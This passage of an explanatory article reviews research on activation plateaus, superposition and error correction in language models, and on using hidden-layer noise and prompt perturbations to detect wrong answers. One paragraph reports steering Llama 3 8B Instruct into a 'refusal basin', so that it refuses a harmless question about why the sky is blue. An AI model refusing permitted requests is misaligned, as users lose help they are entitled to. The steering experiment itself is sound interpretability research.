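Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. According to this theory, a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the residual stream, and it has more features than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) explains that the directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others, an unwanted effect called interference.

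In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a random direction typically has a component of about 0.036 along any other direction. If 100 features are active at full strength, their interference on an inactive feature typically adds up to √100 × 0.036, or 0.36. A model that calculates with such features would need error correction, such as ignoring values below a threshold, to keep errors from growing from layer to layer.

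Error correction of this kind would produce plateaus, because a random disturbance is spread thinly over thousands of features and its effect on each one stays below the threshold. The theory also predicts sensitive directions, because a disturbance concentrated on a few features should cross a threshold at a smaller size.

Heimersheim tested the second prediction by moving base vectors towards either other real vectors or random ones. He expected moves towards real vectors to involve relatively few features, and these moves changed the output sooner. For the random vectors, he avoided noise of equal strength in every direction because it had much less effect than noise with the covariance of real vectors, and so would have exaggerated the result.

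Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found another flaw in the comparison. Moving from a base vector a towards a target t means adding part of t − a, which subtracts some of a as well as adding some of t. They made new directions from the difference between two vectors other than a, and tested them on about two million tokens. These directions had less effect than the old ones, and the difference between real and random vectors nearly disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

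This correction applies most clearly to straight steps. In a rotation, only the part of the direction perpendicular to the base vector matters, so subtracting the base vector makes no difference. The original report also found greater sensitivity towards real vectors when it used rotations, but it showed only a few examples. The correction affects the result on plateaus less, because both kinds of base vector were treated the same way.

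The better baseline also partly explained a puzzling result about sparse autoencoders. These networks learn many directions, which researchers treat as candidate features, and approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Replacing a vector with this approximation had changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a random direction, which seemed to be a serious defect. Lee and Heimersheim found that the replacement generally had about the same effect as moving the vector along their new directions, though this varied between layers.

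### Artificial vectors without plateaus

If an activation vector were just a sum of features, one could build an artificial vector with a normal plateau by adding suitable directions from a sparse autoencoder. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small. Their simpler method replaced each active direction with another that is active about equally often, and their more careful method also reproduced angles between the directions.

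The more carefully constructed vectors worked well as targets. When the researchers moved 1,000 real base vectors towards them in steps of 0.5 units, the steepest change came at step 43 on average, compared with step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random ones.

The artificial vectors worked poorly as starting points. The researchers moved away from each kind of vector in a random direction and recorded when the distance at the last layer passed a fixed threshold. Real vectors had the widest plateaus. The more carefully built artificial vectors had plateaus about as wide as those of random vectors, and the simpler ones had narrower plateaus. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction explained little of the gap. A vector can therefore contain plausible features and still be less stable than a real one, perhaps because the chosen features do not normally occur together.

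### The plateau-breaking angle and the exponent p

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) introduced a stricter test of sensitive directions, which checks whether a model responds more to a single candidate feature than to a mixture of two. If a direction is sensitive only because the model responds strongly to everything in that part of the space, the mixture should be about as sensitive.

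They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's vector at layer 2 and measured the resulting distance at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest response along each direction alone and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two, so it falls well into the rise in distance rather than at the edge of the flat region.

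Suppose the plateau breaks at the angle α₁ along the first direction and α₂ along the second. The researchers make both directions perpendicular to the base vector and to each other, then mix them in the proportions cos φ and sin φ. They fit the breaking angle α of the mixture with the equation

(sin α × cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α × sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

The exponent p sets the shape of the boundary. With p = 2 the boundary is an ellipse. If the two angles are equal, the ellipse is a circle, and a mixture of the directions needs the same rotation as either direction alone. With larger p the boundary bulges outwards between the two directions, so a mixture needs a larger rotation. As p grows without limit, the boundary approaches a square, and the plateau breaks only when one of the directions reaches its own threshold.

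If both single directions break at the same angle, the sine of the breaking angle for an equal mixture is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

| p | Increase in the sine for an equal mixture | Breaking angle if single directions break at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 30.0° |
| 2.03 | 0.5% | 30.2° |
| 2.42 | 6% | 32.1° |
| 3 | 12% | 34.1° |
| no limit | 41% | 45.0° |

The natural baseline is p = 2 because, by the small-noise rule, the squared output change close to any input is the squared length of Jδ, which depends only on products of pairs of disturbance values. Such an expression has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so it cannot make a larger number of feature directions all more sensitive than their mixtures, as superposition would require. A value of p above 2 can, because a mixture of two directions then has less effect than either direction alone. With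 equal thresholds and p = 4, for example, each half of an equal mixture contributes a quarter of a single direction's effect, so the total is half that effect.

### Results in six models and a toy model

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate features with three kinds of control.

| Directions | How the researchers found them | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
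| Contrastive | average difference between paired texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | the most active learned directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | a search for directions that change later layers most | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | average difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | directions in which activation vectors vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
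| Random | equal chance of every direction | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The comparison with random differences is the most informative, because those directions have the covariance of real vectors and differ from the contrastive ones only in that the paired texts share no concept. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, since its interval nearly reaches 2.

The contrastive result comes from 318 pairs made from 33 directions, which cover languages, programming languages and concepts such as wealth and gender. When the researchers gradually turned such directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean p stayed above 2, between 2.24 and 2.63, in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and with other layers, thresholds, texts and response measures.

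Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers also tested the method on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input. It had 1,024 hidden units and between 4,096 and 16,384 known features. The value of p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 for directions further from them. It was 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features. The values in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of more sharply distinguished features. Because the artificial network was designed to remove noise, these results support the measurement method but do not show that language models work the same way.

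The difference between 2.03 and 2.42 is consistent but modest. It means that a mixture needs about 6% more rotation, measured by the sine (see the first table). A purely linear effect could also produce a bulge of that size if the effects of the two directions partly cancelled later in the network. For an equal mixture, a cosine of −0.11 between their effects would be enough. The cancellation would have to be systematic to explain the average over hundreds of pairs, and reversing one direction in each pair would test for it. The effects would then reinforce each other and p would fall below 2, whereas separate thresholds for each feature would keep p above 2.

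The choice of Gemma-2-9B is surprising, since Janiak and colleagues had called Gemma an exception in 2024. They did not specify which Gemma model they meant or how its curves differed. They also interpolated between texts, while the 2026 experiments rotate vectors towards chosen directions, so the two results may be compatible. Measuring p does not require a very flat start, because the threshold is half the maximum response. The results in the other five models support the main finding whether or not Gemma is an exception.

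### Searching for features with plateaus

A test that separates features from other directions without labelled data would be useful, and one could try to find new features by searching for the directions with the highest p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments and found directions with high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p above 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

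*In search of natural features* (2026) describes a similar outcome with a different score, which measures how much more one feedforward network in GPT-2 small amplifies a direction when that direction is strongly active than when it is weakly active. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than ordinary activation vectors, but they were not maxima of the score. Searches for maxima from more than 100,000 starting tokens always ended at one of four directions, roughly associated with the word "the", blank spaces, continuations of words and abstract nouns. The work is preliminary, and the number of maxima depends on details of the set-up.

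Ferreira da Silva later applied the exponent test to directions from an Anthropic paper in the model Qwen3.6-27B and concluded that they are not aligned with the model's features. This conclusion is valid only if a direction must have a high p to be a feature. Other researchers had replicated many of the Anthropic paper's key results in the same model, so a direction may fail the test and still be useful.

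### Basins in newer models

Finlayson and colleagues studied Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved a vector around a full circle and measured how fast the output moved at each angle. Where the output moves slowly, a block brings nearby vectors closer together. They call such an area a basin.

When the circle passed through two real vectors, a barrier of high speed usually lay between them, so each vector had its own basin. Two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones usually shared a basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones well, scoring from 0.938 to 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

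This partly disagrees with the 2024 results on GPT-2 small, in which random vectors had no plateau. In the newer models, artificial vectors also lay in areas of low speed, and the speed at a single vector did not distinguish real from artificial ones. The models differ, and Finlayson and colleagues measured the response over only a few blocks, often with almost all the context removed. Flatness around one vector may therefore be a less reliable sign of a real activation than a boundary between two vectors.

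They also found signs that models correct artificial vectors. Real vectors normally grow longer from block to block, but artificial ones often shrank at first. After more blocks, their growth rate approached that of real vectors. This is consistent with later blocks moving the artificial vectors to more normal regions, although a similar growth rate does not prove that the vectors have become similar.

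The clearest evidence that basins affect a model's behaviour comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change what the model writes. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the token's residual-stream vector landed in the middle of the Chinese basin. On web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese in 77.9% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The share of tokens in other scripts fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain was small but statistically significant, and larger on web text than on the Wikipedia text used to tune the fixed strength.

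### Four explanations

Superposition is only one possible reason for plateaus. In a post about their paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they cannot directly show that models compute in superposition. They found evidence of feature-specific error correction, which they believe computing in superposition would require. But a model with fewer features than dimensions could also correct errors this way, since any network can benefit from ignoring weak signals.

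The paper also considers learned robustness, the possibility that training creates broad regions where the output is stable, without any mechanism aimed at interference. This fits the gradual appearance of plateaus during training, but does not by itself explain why single contrastive directions have more effect than their mixtures.

Alternatively, real activation vectors may lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later blocks may push nearby vectors back onto it. This would explain why sums of plausible features, which may lie off the surface, lack normal plateaus, and why artificial vectors gradually come to behave more like real ones. The authors consider this explanation broadly compatible with their values of p, but they did not derive a value of p from it.

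A commenter on the 2024 report gave a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on superposition. Many slightly different texts should lead to nearly the same prediction, so a model that predicts well must be insensitive to small changes around real activations. Training doesn't require this insensitivity around vectors far from any real text. Most random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses, so changes along them have little effect.

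Heimersheim accepted that his results did not distinguish between models with and without superposition, but replied that the commenter's argument gave no mechanism for the insensitivity. Training may favour plateaus because they help the model predict well, and the model may produce them through thresholds in its feedforward networks. The commenter's argument also does not predict the results of the experiments on p, because a model that simply read off each direction linearly would give p = 2.

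### Plateaus and correct answers

A plateau shows that later blocks treat a range of vectors nearly alike, but they may still treat them incorrectly, as did Duch's networks that gave every wine the same label. In one experiment, Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved the vector of only the first token of its reply into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer this harmless question, and the vectors of the following tokens stayed in the refusal basin.

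A wide plateau does not guarantee that small edits to a text are harmless either. Replacing "very" with "in" changes one word but moves the vector across a boundary. Many of the vectors in between may not correspond to any text, like the hidden activity that no input could produce in the parity networks. Heimersheim's 40° applies to random directions. Some directions have a much larger effect, and the MELBO search is designed to find them. Similarly, a chosen change to a picture can have more effect than strong random noise.

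The 2024 studies used text from web pages and books, where several continuations may be equally good, so their curves cannot show whether plateaus are wider around correct predictions. One could test this by comparing the plateau-breaking angle for questions the model answers correctly and incorrectly, at equal levels of confidence.

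## Noise as a test of a language model's answers

If wrong answers rest on narrower plateaus than right ones, noise should change the wrong answers more often. Researchers can check this on questions with known answers. They ask a model the same question several times, each time adding noise to the hidden activity or slightly changing the prompt, and see whether the answers that vary tend to be the wrong ones.

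### Noise in the hidden layers

A common way to check for unreliable answers is to ask the model the same question several times, letting it pick each word at random according to the probabilities it calculates. A setting called the temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and higher temperatures make it pick unlikely words more often. If the answers differ between runs, the user has reason to doubt them.

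Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, added noise to this procedure.

1. At the start of a run, draw a list of random numbers between 0 and a maximum α. For school mathematics with Llama-2-7B-chat, α was 0.07.
2. While the model writes, add these numbers to the activations of the feedforward networks in roughly the top third of the blocks. In this model, those are blocks 20 to 32 of 32.
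3. Pick each word at random as usual, at temperature 0.5.
4. Repeat with new random numbers until there are ten runs, and count the final answers.
5. Calculate the answer entropy, −sum of p × log p, where p is each answer's share of the runs. Flag the question if the result exceeds a threshold.

Within a run, every selected block gets the same numbers, because independent noise in different blocks would partly cancel out in the residual stream.

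Liu and colleagues tried this with six models on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), CSQA (multiple-choice common sense) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). They counted a question as answered wrongly if the most frequent of its ten answers was wrong. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question answered wrongly has higher entropy than a randomly chosen question answered correctly, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary repeated sampling and the second is for sampling with noise.

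| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.4 → 57.1 | 59.0 → 61.7 | 68.7 → 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5 → 82.7 | 70.7 → 72.8 | 77.4 → 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9 → 72.5 | 75.1 → 76.6 | 82.0 → 82.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 → 78.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 | 75.9 → 77.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.6 → 76.1 | 70.6 → 71.6 | 74.0 → 75.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2 → 79.3 | 67.6 → 69.1 | 73.4 → 75.1 |

The average gain is 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of noise builds up over the many steps of a written calculation, whereas TriviaQA needs only a short answer. Adding noise requires no extra runs of the model and causes no noticeable delay, but it requires access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models do not have.

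The comparison somewhat favours the noise, because Liu and colleagues chose α from six values for each model and data set, using labelled validation questions, but left the temperature of the ordinary method at 0.5. Raising the temperature might have achieved part of the gain, but probably not all of it, since on GSM8K the ordinary method stopped improving between temperatures 0.8 and 1.0, and adding noise at 0.8 still helped. When they used one noise level per model, scaled to the size of its activations, Llama-3.2-3B reached 79.9% on GSM8K instead of 82.7%.

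### Noise that breaks the model

Strong enough noise would scatter the answers to every question, making disagreement useless as a test. The model should therefore be about as accurate with noise as without it. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B's most frequent answer was right for 23.6% of questions without noise and 24.1% with it, so the noise had not reduced its accuracy.

Other kinds of noise are more harmful. When Liu and colleagues randomly switched off 1% of the feedforward outputs in the upper blocks, accuracy on CSQA fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With their usual noise, accuracy was 70.8%.

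Noise may also affect answers in ways unrelated to how well the model knows them. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes tests that disturb the activations for a sentence in the prompt and ask the model a question about it with two possible answers. If a model can detect noise, a changed answer could partly be a reaction to the noise.

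### Why hidden noise and random words measure different things

Suppose the deciding word of an answer is either "3" or "4". For one question, the model gives "3" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 40%, and adding noise to the hidden units hardly changes these probabilities. Sampling at temperature 1 produces "4" in about four runs out of ten. If we instead add noise and always pick the most likely word, every run gives "3".

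For another question, the model gives "3" a probability of 95% and "4" the remaining 5%, so the net input for "3" is 2.9 higher. If hidden noise shifts this difference with a standard deviation of 2.9, the flip-rate formula predicts that "4" will rank above "3" in 16% of runs. Sampling without noise would produce "4" in only 5%. The model's high probability for "3" therefore depends on activations that a small disturbance can change.

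The first kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric, is the spread in the data themselves, such as when several continuations of a text are equally reasonable. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from having learned from limited data. A slightly different training run would have produced a slightly different network, and if those networks would give different answers to a question, the training data did not determine the answer. Adding a fixed number to a unit throughout a run has about the same effect as changing one of the constants that training adjusted, so Liu and colleagues treat each noisy run as a run of a slightly different network.

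On GSM8K, they calculated each question's entropy once with random words only and once with noise only. The two entropies had a correlation of 0.58, so each method found some instability that the other missed. This supports combining the two methods, but it is weaker evidence that the noise measures epistemic uncertainty, because nobody has shown that the noisy networks resemble those that training could have produced.

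### Ten runs for each of three questions

This invented example shows what the entropy can and cannot detect. It uses base-10 logarithms, so the score for ten runs ranges from 0 (all answers the same) to 1 (all answers different).

| Question | Correct answer | Answers in ten runs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 15% of 60? | 9 | 9 ten times | 0 |
| A coat costs €80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? | €100 | €96 ten times | 0 |
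| What is 47 × 86? | 4,042 | 4,032 four times, 4,042 three times, 3,942 twice, 4,142 once | 0.56 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the test flags the multiplication problem, where the most frequent answer is wrong. It passes the coat problem because the model makes the same mistake every time, adding 20% of 80 instead of dividing 80 by 0.8. No threshold can separate this answer from the correct 9, since both have an entropy of 0. The entropy depends only on how the ten answers compare with one another. More runs would put a tighter limit on how often the model might give another answer, as in the calculations for image classifiers, but would not show whether €96 is right.

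The test can also raise a false alarm. If the model had given 4,042 four times and 4,032 three times, the most frequent answer would have been right, but the entropy would still be 0.56.

Instability can still help identify wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones are unanimous. Then 20 of the 30 answers that vary are wrong (67%), compared with 10 of the 70 unanimous ones (14%). A user who checks only the answers that vary would find two thirds of the errors.

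### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like the one about the coat. They asked models questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, they called the original a self-consistent error.

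They then tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. In four models, its AUROC was between 82% and 92% for errors that varied but between 36% and 54% for self-consistent ones. Scores at or below 50% are expected for self-consistent errors because a unanimous wrong answer can tie with a unanimous right one and has lower entropy than any right answer that varies, so the test rates it as especially trustworthy. The two scores slightly above 50% may come from small differences in how the researchers sampled or grouped the answers.

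Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a greater share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues did not add hidden noise, which might make some of these errors less consistent. A model that gives one wrong word a probability of 99.9% will almost always repeat it under sampling, although hidden noise might still change how the model ranks the words. Liu and colleagues do not report separate results for answers that were unanimous without noise, so it is unclear how much of their gain comes from those answers. Neither sampling nor hidden noise would expose an error on a wide plateau, where small changes in hidden activity leave the answer the same.

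Hidden activity can help more when researchers have labelled examples of errors. On SciQ, semantic entropy scored 48% at detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers the model repeats when asked again, while a small classifier trained on the model's activation vectors scored 82.5%. The activations therefore differed between many right and wrong answers even when the replies did not vary.

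A second model also helps, because models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues fed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Llama3.1-70B and trained a classifier on Llama's activations. This classifier scored 87.4% alone and 87.9% when combined with the first classifier, so nearly all of the improvement came from the larger second model.

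### Changing the prompt but not the answer

Someone without access to a model's activations can still test it by changing its prompt. A question with a typing error, new wording or a different layout is the text counterpart of a noisy copy, because the correct answer should stay the same. Putting new numbers into a mathematics problem is a looser version of this test, because the method of solving the problem stays the same and the researcher can calculate the new answer.

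These changes are harder to control than Gaussian noise, partly because their size is hard to measure. The number of altered characters is a poor measure, because deleting "not" removes only three letters but reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording changes most of the letters and may preserve it. A misspelling that a reader hardly notices may also split a word into several tokens, giving the model a rather different input. Researchers also have to decide which kinds of typing error or rewording to include, so they can't average over all possible changes as they can with Gaussian noise.

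Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model write altered versions of 100 GSM8K problems at five levels of severity. She measured the size of a change as the share of the character sequence that differed. Automatic checks, including tests that the numbers and meaning were unchanged, rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 versions. She then tested four models, none of them among today's strongest.

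| Model | Unchanged | Reworded | Typing errors | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| phi4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 47.2% | 73.2% |

The first column is ordinary accuracy. The others give more weight to heavily altered versions, so they would be lower than the first if most failures occurred there. With only 100 original problems, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The 25-point fall for phi4-mini with typing errors is too large to be chance, and the 8-point fall for gpt-4o-mini with a new layout probably is too. The two stronger models hardly changed.

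### Larger drops on multiple-choice questions

Strong models did worse in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which used six multiple-choice tests. Changes to individual words, such as typing errors and missing or split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3, averaged over the tests. Rewording lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply to its normal use.

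The method partly explains why the drops are so large. For each group of changes, Romanou and colleagues report the most harmful one on each test, and the worst of several results will look bad partly by chance. The typing errors they introduced were also severe, since each word had a 50% chance of being altered. But even putting five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt, which left the question untouched, lowered Llama3.1-8B's score by up to 21.6 points. Some of this loss may come from answers in the wrong format, because the scoring program accepted only a letter inside a specified tag.

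Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, but only slightly less sensitive. The drop from word-level changes shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The effect of rewording depends on who or what does it. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword questions and suspect it may have made them easier by standardising the language. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) separates changes of vocabulary from changes of sentence structure. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changing the vocabulary lowered the scores of 23 models by an average of 7.72 points, while changing the sentence structure lowered them by only 1.64.

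As with distorted pictures, average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when questions were reworded, even though some answers went from wrong to right.

Romanou and colleagues measure such changes with a brittleness score. If a model answers a share p of a question's versions correctly, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). The score is the average of these values divided by the total variance of correctness. For three questions with p = 1, 0 and 0.5, the within-question values are 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.083. The total variance is 0.25, so the brittleness is one third. Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each version ran only once and some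 answers might have changed even if the question had not. A question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to the numerator, as in the entropy test.

Liu and colleagues tested whether disagreement between versions of a prompt would help a user find wrong answers, which the results above do not show. They shuffled the worked examples that precede each question. With Llama-3.2-3B, shuffling alone raised the AUROC from 70.7% to 72.1% on CSQA and from 77.4% to 78.3% on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 76.5% to 76.1% on GSM8K. Adding noise to the hidden units as well gave the best result on all three, though on GSM8K nearly all of the gain came from the noise.

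### New numbers in an old problem

Rewritten problems became a popular test for memorisation. In the 2024 GSM-Symbolic study, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the language models. Because the 50 versions of each problem are not independent, they used a statistical model that allows each template its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 language models then showed a significant change in accuracy. The other 12 may also have been affected, because 100 templates may be too few to detect a small effect.

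They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers. After they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote a short program for a computer to run, large numbers no longer reduced accuracy significantly. Some of the original drop therefore came from harder arithmetic. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also notes that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints. All 20 models are now old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

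### Changes that alter the meaning

An altered prompt, like a very noisy picture, may no longer have the same correct answer as the original. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions, and it found only five that had lost essential information, for example because the change had broken up the words "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5's judgements 94% of the time. Errors in this check are therefore unlikely to explain drops of several points.

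Researchers can also change the meaning of an input deliberately to see whether a model is too stable, which a test that rewards only unchanged answers would count as good behaviour. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited programming tasks and gave them to six leading models of the time. When they changed a single quantifier, a word such as "all" or "some", so that the task required a different program, only 54% of the programs reflected the change. When they deleted 90% of the prompt, the models still passed the original tests in 85% of cases. Golsefid gave her four models problems with an impossible premise. Three of them detected the impossible premise in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated an answer as usual.

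### Questions seen in training

A model may pass a programming test even when most of the task is missing, because it saw the task during training. GSM8K and TriviaQA are also public, so many models have probably seen some of their questions. A model that has memorised an answer will probably still give it despite noise in its hidden units or typing errors in the question, which would make the model look more stable than it is on new questions.

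Changing the numbers in a question can expose memorisation, but the evidence is rarely clear. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in accuracy other than patterns learned from the training data. But the drop was no longer significant when they changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, so they could not rule out sensitivity to the format. Newly written questions avoid the problem and are a better basis for choosing the entropy threshold, because a threshold that works for memorised questions may flag too many correct answers on unfamiliar ones.
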